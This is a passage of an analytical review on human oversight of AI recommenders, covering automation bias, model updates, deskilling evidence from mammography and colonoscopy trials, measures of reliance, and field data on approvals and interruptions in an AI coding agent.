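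An upgrade can also make an operator's knowledge of the system outdated. People who use a recommender for long enough may learn where it is likely to fail and check only those cases. A new version may fail less often but in different places. For example, an analyst who checks only the 1,000 low-sun cases out of 10,000 catches 80% of the errors there, but will miss any errors the new version makes in the other 9,000.

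| | Errors in low sun | Other errors | Total errors | Errors left after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 51 | 9 | 60 | 19 |
| New version | 5 | 35 | 40 | 36 |

The new version makes a third fewer errors, but nearly twice as many go unnoticed because the analyst is still checking where the old version failed. If the analyst's trust simply rises with the system's accuracy, they will have even less reason to check elsewhere, and the problem will get worse.

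In experiments that Bansal, Nushi and colleagues reported in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), people who had learned when to override an AI did worse after an update that made it more accurate but introduced errors they did not expect. The researchers proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They found that ordinary retraining often produced incompatible updates, and suggested penalising new errors during training, which can reduce accuracy somewhat.

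A high compatibility score can be misleading when errors are rare. If the new version's 35 errors outside low sun are all cases the old version got right, its score is 9,905 out of 9,940, or 99.6%, but those 35 cases account for nearly all the errors the analyst now misses. A count of new errors, with a description of where they occur, would be more useful to the analyst.

Language models have the same problem. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues reported that updated models failed some tasks their predecessors had got right, and that extra training could reduce the number of these failures. Upgrades probably cause the most trouble for operators of moderately reliable systems, who have seen enough errors to learn a pattern. An operator whose system fails once in ten thousand cases may never have learned a pattern that an upgrade could change.

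### Looking competent

Operators can also judge a recommendation by their own knowledge of the subject, but using a recommender may affect that knowledge. *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems* (Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues, 2019) tested what people learned about a task while a recommender helped them. In one study, 526 people chose films from a database, and in the other, 529 played a repeated game in which diners who split the bill each choose a cheap or an expensive dish. Participants took a knowledge test before and after. The researchers varied whether the recommender explained itself, whether users could adjust it, and whether it made errors.

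People learned most from the version with none of these features. Compared with that version, letting users adjust the recommender lowered their later scores by about half a standard deviation in both studies. Explanations lowered scores by 0.30 standard deviations in the film study, which fell just short of statistical significance, and by 0.46 in the game study. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that features that make a system look competent can lead users to form false beliefs about the domain.

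The film study suggests how this might happen. A horror fan who filters for horror films sees mostly horror and may come to believe it is the highest-rated genre. A targeting analyst who limits a list to sites near roads could likewise conclude that the enemy keeps its vehicles near roads. If the recommender then ranks a roadside site first, the analyst's own belief will seem to confirm the ranking, although both came from the same filter.

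The evidence that apparent competence is the cause is less convincing. Errors should make a system look less competent, yet they lowered scores by 0.39 and 0.48. Perhaps anything that makes a recommender more complicated or harder to follow takes attention away from the task. The effects also were not additive, since explanations and adjustment together did less harm in the film study than adjustment alone.

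Lower scores did not always mean that people knew less than when they began. Average scores fell from 45.0% to 42.5% in the film study but rose from 73.5% to 77.3% in the game, so many players were learning, though more slowly than they might have. In an earlier version of the game, which presented the recommender as a tool instead of a named adviser, players learned similar amounts whatever features the recommender had. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that the presentation made the difference, but they did not compare the two presentations directly.

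## Can an operator catch errors in advice that is usually better than their own judgement?

An operator may miss a wrong recommendation because they did not check it properly, or because they could not have judged it even with careful checking. Inadequate checking was the main problem in the space-capsule experiment, because nearly every student who worked by hand identified the fault that the recommender misdiagnosed.

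Checking more carefully helps less when the recommender is usually more accurate than the operator. Suppose the software marks a warehouse as a weapons store because of a pattern in thousands of truck movements. The analyst can open every image and still have no good reason to agree or disagree. An analyst who disagrees anyway may replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. The earlier calculation of when a check is worth making did not include that risk.

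### When review helps

Whether review improves on the recommender depends on its reliability, a, and on two rates that describe the operator. The wrongful override rate, f, is the share of right recommendations that the operator replaces with a wrong decision. The rescue rate, r, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator replaces with a right one. The final decision is right if the operator keeps a right recommendation or rescues a wrong one, so

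joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

Without review, accuracy is simply a. Review therefore helps only if

(1 − a)r > af

The operator has to correct more recommendations than they wrongly override. The table shows 10,000 cases for an operator who corrects half of the wrong recommendations and wrongly overrides 5% of the right ones.

| Recommender alone | Errors rescued | Right decisions spoiled | With review |
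|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 400 | 86.0% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 250 | 475 | 92.8% |
| 99% | 50 | 495 | 94.6% |

The operator is equally good in every row. Review stops helping once the recommender's reliability reaches r / (r + f), or about 91%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right recommendations to wrongly override. Above that point, a better recommender still improves the final decisions, but by less than it would if nobody reviewed its recommendations. At 99% reliability, an operator who corrects half of the errors makes the decisions worse overall if they wrongly override more than about one right recommendation in 200.

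The formula weights all mistakes equally and leaves out the operator's time. With a target list, a wrongful override may let an enemy vehicle escape, while an error the operator misses may kill civilians. At 99% reliability, the operator in the table does more good than harm if a missed error is at least ten times as bad as a wrongful override, and many people would say it is.

The formula also holds f and r fixed, although both may change with a. An operator who knows that the recommender has improved should override it less often, which lowers both rates. Signal detection theory indicates how much less. Someone who rejects half of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones has a d-prime of about 1.64 for telling them apart. Suppose the decision is a plain yes or no, so that rejecting a wrong answer always gives the right one, and the evidence follows the theory's usual normal curves.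 The best rates for that operator are then:

| Reliability | Best wrongful override rate | Best rescue rate | Accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8% | 49% | 86.0% |
| 99% | 0.015% | 2.4% | 99.01% |

The operator's willingness to override is almost ideal for the 80% recommender. With the 99% one, the same operator should override about four recommendations in 10,000, which would correct two or three of the 100 errors and reverse one or two correct recommendations. Lowering their willingness to override removes the harm, but the review then has almost no effect. It becomes useful again only if the operator gets better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. That may get harder as recommenders improve, if the remaining errors are the ones that are difficult to spot.

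People do not seem to adjust how much they rely on an aid to small differences in its reliability. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, had 36 people look for financial fraud, first alone and then with an aid that highlighted important information. They told some participants that the aid was 100% reliable, others that it was 90% or 80% reliable, and the rest nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed it was 100% reliable followed it systematically. Each group had only about nine people, so the experiment could not have detected a modest difference between the 80% and 90% groups.

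### Combinations that do worse than the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

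On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

Part of this split may arise simply because a weak AI leaves its reviewers more errors to correct. But Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI was equally accurate on two tasks, with the same interface and pool of participants.

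| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These figures and the formula imply that participants judging hotel reviews replaced at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers with wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its wrong answers. Participants identifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in other ways. A person can check a bird's name against the picture, whereas a fake review may contain nothing that gives it away.

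Whether combining people with AI helps depends on whether the combination is compared with the people alone or the AI alone. A hospital that is not allowed to let software decide by itself would still gain from a combination that beats its doctors, even if the software would have done better without them. When the AI was the better performer, people improved more with its help than people did on average, but not enough to match it.

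The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for and read the papers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. This shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap and the tasks are different, so it is not good evidence that the problem is getting worse.

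Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so most experiments on working with generative AI can't show whether the person improved on the AI's answer. The results also vary so much between experiments that an average is a poor guide to any particular job. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extraction errors probably remain, though these would have to be biased in one direction to produce the shortfall.

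### Why people override good advice

In a study of lung cancer diagnosis from CT scans, experienced radiologists were correct about 60% of the time and the software about 80%. Radiologists who used the software did better than before, but worse than the software alone. Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey describe the same pattern in a 2025 paper, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* explains it for general readers, with examples from baggage screening, face matching and sports betting.

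In-Mind gives three reasons why people don't accept every recommendation. People who carry legal and moral responsibility for a decision want to contribute to it, and approving every recommendation feels wrong to them. They underestimate how good the system is, even after seeing its record. They also trust human judgement more than a machine's. The last two reasons fit the trust experiments with loans, X-rays and a chemical plant.

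All three explanations concern operators' willingness to accept advice. If they were the whole explanation, an employer could solve the problem by persuading operators to accept more of it. The d-prime calculation suggests that, with a 99% reliable system, this would bring combined accuracy back up to about 99%, but no higher.

The article also argues that the older worry about automation bias is misplaced now that systems are so accurate. This seems too hasty, because the same operator can follow bad advice, which lowers r, and reject good advice, which raises f. A doctor might override 5% of the software's correct diagnoses because they conflict with a first impression, and accept 90% of the wrong ones because they look reasonable. Schoeffer (2025) similarly distinguishes people's reliance on an AI from the quality of their decisions. If two doctors each change ten of the software's 100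 diagnoses, their reliance is identical, but one may have corrected ten errors and the other introduced ten.

The prescribing experiment is a clear case of automation bias in medicine. In-Mind cites another, a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which faulty computer output led radiologists to miss cancers. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) also links inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. Responsibility can push doctors towards agreeing with the software as well as away from it. The computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that a doctor who wrongly overrules the software will have to defend that choice, so agreeing may feel safer.

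### Knowing which answers to doubt

An operator who is less accurate than the recommender overall could still be useful by being right where it is wrong, which researchers call complementarity. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for complementarity in answers to questions on science, facts, long documents and the detection of deception. More than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the questions. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time.

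Using the human answer where the model was unsure and the people were more confident raised accuracy to 69.3%. The possible gain was limited because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. The model was wrong on about 31%, so even choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have corrected fewer than three in ten of the model's errors and raised accuracy to about 78%.

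The model's confidence did not identify those questions either. It was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the deception tasks it predicted correctness no better than chance. A recommender that displays its confidence may therefore direct its operator to the wrong cases.

Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which the model was least confident. On the 122 questions in this test, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question.

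| Questions the model got | Change in people's accuracy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +17.4 points | Yes |
| Wrong | +5.3 points | No |

The model answered fewer than two-fifths of the questions correctly, but those questions accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. People did better mainly because they adopted good answers. They also tended to fix on the model's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. When a task was tedious, some used a suggestion as a shortcut without checking it.

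The difference between the two rows, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence of overreliance, is weaker evidence than it looks. If wrong suggestions had misled people on balance, accuracy on those questions should have fallen, but it rose slightly. With so few questions, the two gains may also differ only by chance, even though one is statistically significant and the other is not. It is safer to conclude that the model's answers did little to help people notice its mistakes.

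The participants were not experts, which matters most for the science questions, where a physicist might catch many errors that a member of the public could not. A stronger model would probably leave fewer errors of that kind, so the experiment doesn't show how well experts could do with current systems.

The most encouraging results came from tasks where people and the model noticed different things. In one set of conversations, people were better at spotting attempts to manipulate someone, and the model was better at spotting technical threats. People got 50 of the 60 test items right and the model got 49. In another set, people recognised signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. Overall accuracy can therefore understate an operator's value as a reviewer, if somebody knows which cases to send them.

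### Mammograms

Breast screening shows that software can improve doctors' work on a large scale. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to either AI-supported screening or ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

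| | Two radiologists | With AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

False alarms did not rise significantly, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but that difference could be due to chance.

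The trial had no group in which the software read the mammograms alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software. The radiologists also did more than approve or reject a verdict. The software redirected their time towards the mammograms it rated riskier, which may account for part of the benefit.

An earlier Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, addresses the question more directly. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The radiologist may have caught a few cancers that the AI missed. But the margins of error overlap, and the ratios don't include false alarms, which a radiologist could reduce or increase.

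People and software may also miss different cancers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined 95 cancers. The AI missed eight, and 15 were missed by at least one human first reader. These totals cannot be compared directly, because a cancer counted as missed by people even if only one reader missed it. The tumours that the AI missed were smaller on average, while those that people missed were more often lobular cancers or subtle differences between the two breasts. Because the missed cancers differed in kind, a second reader still has something to contribute.

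Whether a system is better than the operator is also less simple than the formula makes it seem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first human reader on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. Its published rates imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 women, about 17 of whom had a cancer that was found within 39 months.

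| | First reader | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| False alarms | 47 | 56 |
| Women judged correctly | 94.3% | 93.6% |

The software is slightly worse than the radiologist by the measure in the formula, but most patients would probably still prefer it, because a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary second appointment. A reviewer who rarely found a cancer the software had missed could still help by dismissing its false alarms, as long as they didn't also dismiss the extra cancers it finds.

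When the researchers ran the system at 12 clinics without letting it affect care, they found that the data had shifted and the system's threshold needed adjusting. A radiologist who looks at one mammogram at a time would hardly notice such a fault, but someone who compares results across clinics could, even if they read individual images no better than the software.

### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

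So far we have assumed that the operator's ability stays fixed as the recommender improves. But using the recommender may weaken that ability, just as Bainbridge expected automation to weaken manual control skills. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

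*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study by Budzyń and colleagues that started the debate. Four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had been in practice for an average of 28 years, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

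The difference persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex, among other factors. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives the rate with the software on as 25.3%. That is better than the same doctors' rate without the software in the same months, but no better than their rate before it was introduced. A trial that began after the software arrived would have recorded a benefit because it would have had no earlier rate for comparison.

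A meta-analysis of 44 of the trials that made the software popular found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with the software and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that some doctors in the comparison groups had already become used to the software. If so, its true benefit could be smaller. As Zhou points out, nobody can tell without knowing which of those doctors had used it before.

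The study's findings could have other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Zhou adds that the patients in the two periods differed, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced ones hardly changed.

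Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. A change of habit seems more likely. Eye-tracking research by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on. Doctors who are used to waiting for a marker might search less widely on days when there is none, while still being able to search as they used to.

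Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths might put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. This is plausible, but the study measured neither activity. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń and two colleagues say they meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials must establish whether the effect is real.

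*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
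|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the less experienced doctors. Neither group was significantly better or worse after its removal than before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish study's main estimate, but not a smaller one. Three of the six experienced doctors found fewer polyps at the end, and three found more.

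The results of both trials can be correct. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other examinations when the researchers measured them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once the software is no longer in use. A temporary decline would fit a habit of waiting for markers better than a loss of skill. The Norwegian doctors also used a different product, and the less experienced among them may have gained skill through practice, which could hide a loss.

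Training with software might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software got better results in later independent colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

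If the decline is real, it matters more when the doctor works alone than when they check a recommender's advice. The Polish detection rate fell by about a fifth. Suppose the share of wrong recommendations that an operator corrects fell by the same proportion, from 50% to 40%, while they still wrongly overrode 5% of the right ones. With an 80% reliable recommender, joint accuracy would drop from 86% to 84%. With a 99% reliable one, it would drop by only a tenth of a percentage point, because there are so few errors to correct. The full loss would occur only when the recommender was unavailable, for instance after a cyberattack, and the operator had to do the whole job alone.

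## What do accepted and rejected recommendations reveal about the operator's own assessment?

To calculate rescue and wrongful override rates, a researcher has to know which recommendations were wrong, but employers often have only a log of which ones the operator accepted and rejected. An operator who accepts a recommendation may have reached the same answer independently or may have deferred without assessing the case, and the log looks the same either way.

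### Three analysts with the same record

Suppose each decision is a plain yes or no, and an analyst defers to the recommender in a share q of cases. In the rest, the analyst judges independently and is right with probability h. When the recommender is right, the analyst agrees if they defer or if their own judgement is right:

agreement with a right recommendation = q + (1 − q)h

When the recommender is wrong, the analyst agrees if they defer or if they make the same mistake:

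agreement with a wrong recommendation = q + (1 − q)(1 − h)

The table applies these formulas to three invented analysts.

| | Defers (q) | Own accuracy (h) | Agrees when it is right | Agrees when it is wrong | Overall agreement, 60% reliable | Overall agreement, 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst E | 0% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 58% | 89.2% |
| Analyst F | 50% | 80% | 90% | 60% | 78% | 89.7% |
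| Analyst G | 80% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

Analyst E assesses every case, while Analyst G defers in four cases out of five and guesses in the fifth. With a perfect recommender, all three analysts accept 90% of recommendations and wrongly override the other 10%, so their logs look the same. They differ only in how many wrong recommendations they would correct, which is 90% for Analyst E, 40% for the third analyst and 10% for Analyst G.

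When a recommender is right 60% of the time, the difference between the analysts soon becomes clear. One that is right 99% of the time makes about ten errors in 1,000 cases, of which Analyst E would accept one, Analyst F six and Analyst G nine. At 99.9%, the same 1,000 cases would provide only about one error for comparing the analysts.

Adding the two formulas gives an estimate of deference, q, equal to the sum of the two agreement rates minus 1. For Analyst F, that is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1, or 0.5. The estimate is valid only if the analyst is equally accurate whether the recommender is right or wrong. Suppose an analyst never defers, and is right in 90% of the cases the recommender gets right but only 50% of those it gets wrong, because those cases are hard for everyone. The agreement rates are then 90% and 50%, and the formula gives a deference rate of 40% when the true rate is zero.

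Without such assumptions, the agreement rate is only an upper limit on deference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) derives the same relationship for judges who use a decision aid. A judge's rate of agreement with the algorithm is at least as high as the judge's responsiveness to it, because the judge would have made some of the same decisions without it.

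Examiners face a similar problem when they let job candidates use AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a candidate who can't do the human part of a task submits the AI's answer, which passes with probability c. The candidate's chance of passing is then c + (1 − c)F, where F is the chance that they can do the human part. This has the same form as the agreement formula, with c in place of q and F in place of h.

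If the AI can do the whole task, c is 1 and everyone passes. For a candidate who has an even chance of doing the human part, an examiner needs three times as many questions when c is 0.5 as when c is 0, and nine times as many when c is 0.8. Examiners can find c in advance by running the AI alone, but an employer can't find q that way because it depends on the operator's habits.

Good results can also hide a lack of understanding when no AI is involved. Peh and colleagues cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test.

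### A simulated Mars landing

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) shows how much an operator's final agreement with a recommendation can conceal. In its experiment, participants recruited online commanded a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe along a proposed path or abort. A scripted "AI Mission Computer" advised them. It was right in every mission for the first 90 participants and in 60% of missions for another 90. For the second group, it failed under particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not disclose.

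Some participants learned nothing about the conditions for landing. Others saw three screens showing the navigation satellites, the dust storms and the expected angle of entry, and some of them also had to answer a question about each screen. Everyone who saw the screens then judged whether the conditions were safe. The computer gave its own judgement afterwards, which was always correct, even in the second phase.

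All participants then examined six charts showing heating, acceleration and other aspects of the proposed path, and made a first decision. They made a final decision after seeing the computer's recommendation. Each person completed six practice rounds and then ten missions.

| | Adviser right 100% of the time | Adviser right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First agreement, conditions not shown | 60–85% | 60–75% |
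| First agreement, conditions shown | 80–95% | 55–70% |
| Final agreement | About 90% in every group | No significant difference between groups |
| Final agreement when the adviser was wrong | Never wrong | Fell towards 40% as participants knew more about the conditions |

With the perfect adviser, knowing the conditions improved participants' first decisions but made no apparent difference to their final ones. Participants who had not seen the conditions were often wrong at first, then switched to the adviser's answer, which was always right. To end at 90% accuracy, a group that starts at 70% must switch in at least two-thirds of its disagreements with the adviser, while a group that starts at 88% needs to switch in only a sixth.

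With the less reliable adviser, knowing the conditions had a statistically significant effect on final agreement with wrong advice, but not on final agreement overall. Each participant received only four wrong recommendations, so nearly all the evidence of better judgement came from four decisions per person.

Srivastava and colleagues interpret first agreement as a crude measure of shared situation awareness between person and computer, and treat 60% as the ideal level when the adviser is right 60% of the time. But a participant who accepts 60% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones also reaches that level, and makes the correct decision only 52% of the time. The measure also counts agreement with a wrong recommendation as shared awareness, which is odd.

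The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of awareness for participants who saw no conditions. They reason that good teams share an understanding of the situation, so better decisions indicate a better shared understanding. That inference is weak here, because the participants who saw the conditions also heard the computer's verdict on them before making their "first" decision about the landing. Some of their improvement may have come from deferring to that verdict. In the second phase, if the computer called the conditions risky and then recommended landing, the contradiction would have shown participants that something was wrong. A group that heard the verdict without seeing the conditions would help separate these explanations.

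A follow-up by Srivastava and Feigh (2024), *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared information about the conditions with a one-sentence explanation of the computer's advice. The advice was again right 60% of the time, and the explanation always supported it, even when it was wrong. Participants made the correct final decision about 70% of the time with neither kind of help and about 80% of the time with one or both.

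Final agreement again did not differ significantly between groups, but participants who received only the explanation changed their first decisions to match the computer's slightly more often than those who knew the conditions. So two groups could perform equally well while relying on the computer to different degrees.

The evidence for this difference is modest. The published table gives a p-value below 0.0001 for the effect of the type of help on switching, but the F statistic beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The test also compares all four groups at once rather than the explanation group against the others. Two of the groups came from the earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants among all four at the same time.

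### What a first judgement adds, and what it changes

Recording the operator's judgement before showing the advice reveals whether the two differed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first decision already matches the AI's advice. For this reason, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed participants advice only when it contradicted their answer. In a pilot with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed.

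People treat advice differently once they have committed to an answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, while others saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnoses. They also considered the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the extra agreement among those who saw its advice from the start improved their diagnoses only slightly, because they also accepted more of its errors.

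Experiments that ask for a judgement before showing the recommendation may therefore underestimate how much operators defer at work, where the recommendation usually arrives with the case. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) argues that showing the case and the recommendation together can produce artificially high overreliance, because participants have less reason to engage with the question. This criticism is fair if the experiment represents a student who tries a problem before consulting a chatbot. But if it represents an analyst who opens a list that the software has already ranked, the lower engagement is part of what the experiment should measure.

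Researchers can avoid asking for a first judgement by comparing people who receive advice with a control group that doesn't. If 30% of unaided people disagree with the recommender about a case, and only 10% of advised people do, the advice has removed two-thirds of the disagreement. This method avoids disturbing the advised group's behaviour with an extra question, but it can't identify which individuals deferred.

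*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses both methods, depending on the dataset. In the control-group version, a case counts as zero acceptance if every unaided person already agreed with the AI. As people and AI both improve, more cases will be unanimous, and the average acceptance rate will fall even if nobody has become less willing to defer.

### Other measures of reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty of the experiments recorded participants' first judgement. Twenty used novices, so the common measures of reliance have rarely been tested on experts. Someone who has not assessed the advice at all can get an extreme score on any of these measures.

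| Measure | What it counts | Studies | Extreme score without assessing the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Decisions that match the AI's advice | 8 | 100% by always accepting |
| Switch fraction | First decisions changed after advice | 8 | 0% by never changing |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted | 13 | 0% by always rejecting |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected | 8 | 0% by always accepting |
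| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected when the AI is right | 10 | 100% by always accepting |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept when the AI is wrong | 9 | 100% by never changing |

The last two scores are most useful together. If an operator switches in a fixed share of disagreements regardless of who is right, the scores add up to 100%. A total above 100% means the operator can tell good advice from bad to some extent.

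The scores become hard to estimate as the recommender improves. Suppose an operator's first answer is right 90% of the time, whether or not the recommender is right. If the recommender is right 60% of the time, the operator would start out right and receive wrong advice in about 360 of 1,000 cases. If it is right 99% of the time, this would happen in only about nine, and the operator's relative self-reliance would be calculated from those nine decisions.

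A correct switch to the recommended answer doesn't show whether the person reassessed the case. A radiologist might look at the X-ray again and find a fracture they had overlooked, or might simply defer to the software. Both switches count equally towards relative AI reliance. For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice, but someone who always averages their own estimate with the advice moves halfway without judging whether the advice is good.

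Agreement can also be high because most answers are obvious or set by default. In the veterinary study, only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present, and the form started with every answer set to "no". Someone who left the form untouched without looking at a single X-ray would have been right 93% of the time, and would have agreed with any accurate AI nearly as often.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but in the best cases. The person's shortfall in performance against this ideal is the loss from poor discrimination between cases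 where they should and shouldn't follow the AI.

Suppose an operator and an AI disagree 100 times, and the AI is right in 70 of those cases and the operator in the other 30. An operator who follows the AI only in the 70 cases where it is right makes no mistakes. One who follows it in 70 cases chosen at random gets about 58 decisions right, fewer than the 70 they would get by always following it. Both rely on the AI equally often, so the difference of about 42 decisions comes entirely from how well they discriminate between its correct and incorrect recommendations.

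When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, researchers tend to conclude that they relied on it too little. Yet Guo and colleagues note that most of the loss in some of these experiments came from accepting wrong advice. People can do worse than the AI alone and still lose most from accepting wrong advice if they follow the AI about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases.

### Approvals and interruptions at work

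Field data usually include neither the operator's initial judgement nor a record of which recommendations were wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing, editing and running software. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to full auto-approval and can interrupt the agent while it works.

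People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

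Anthropic suggests that users change strategy as they gain experience, moving from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. This interpretation is plausible, especially in programming, where a user can ignore the individual steps and test the finished code.

But interruptions may rise without any improvement in monitoring. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt, so a fair comparison would also count refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and harder tasks need more human input. And users who reach 750 sessions may have behaved differently from the start than those who stopped earlier.

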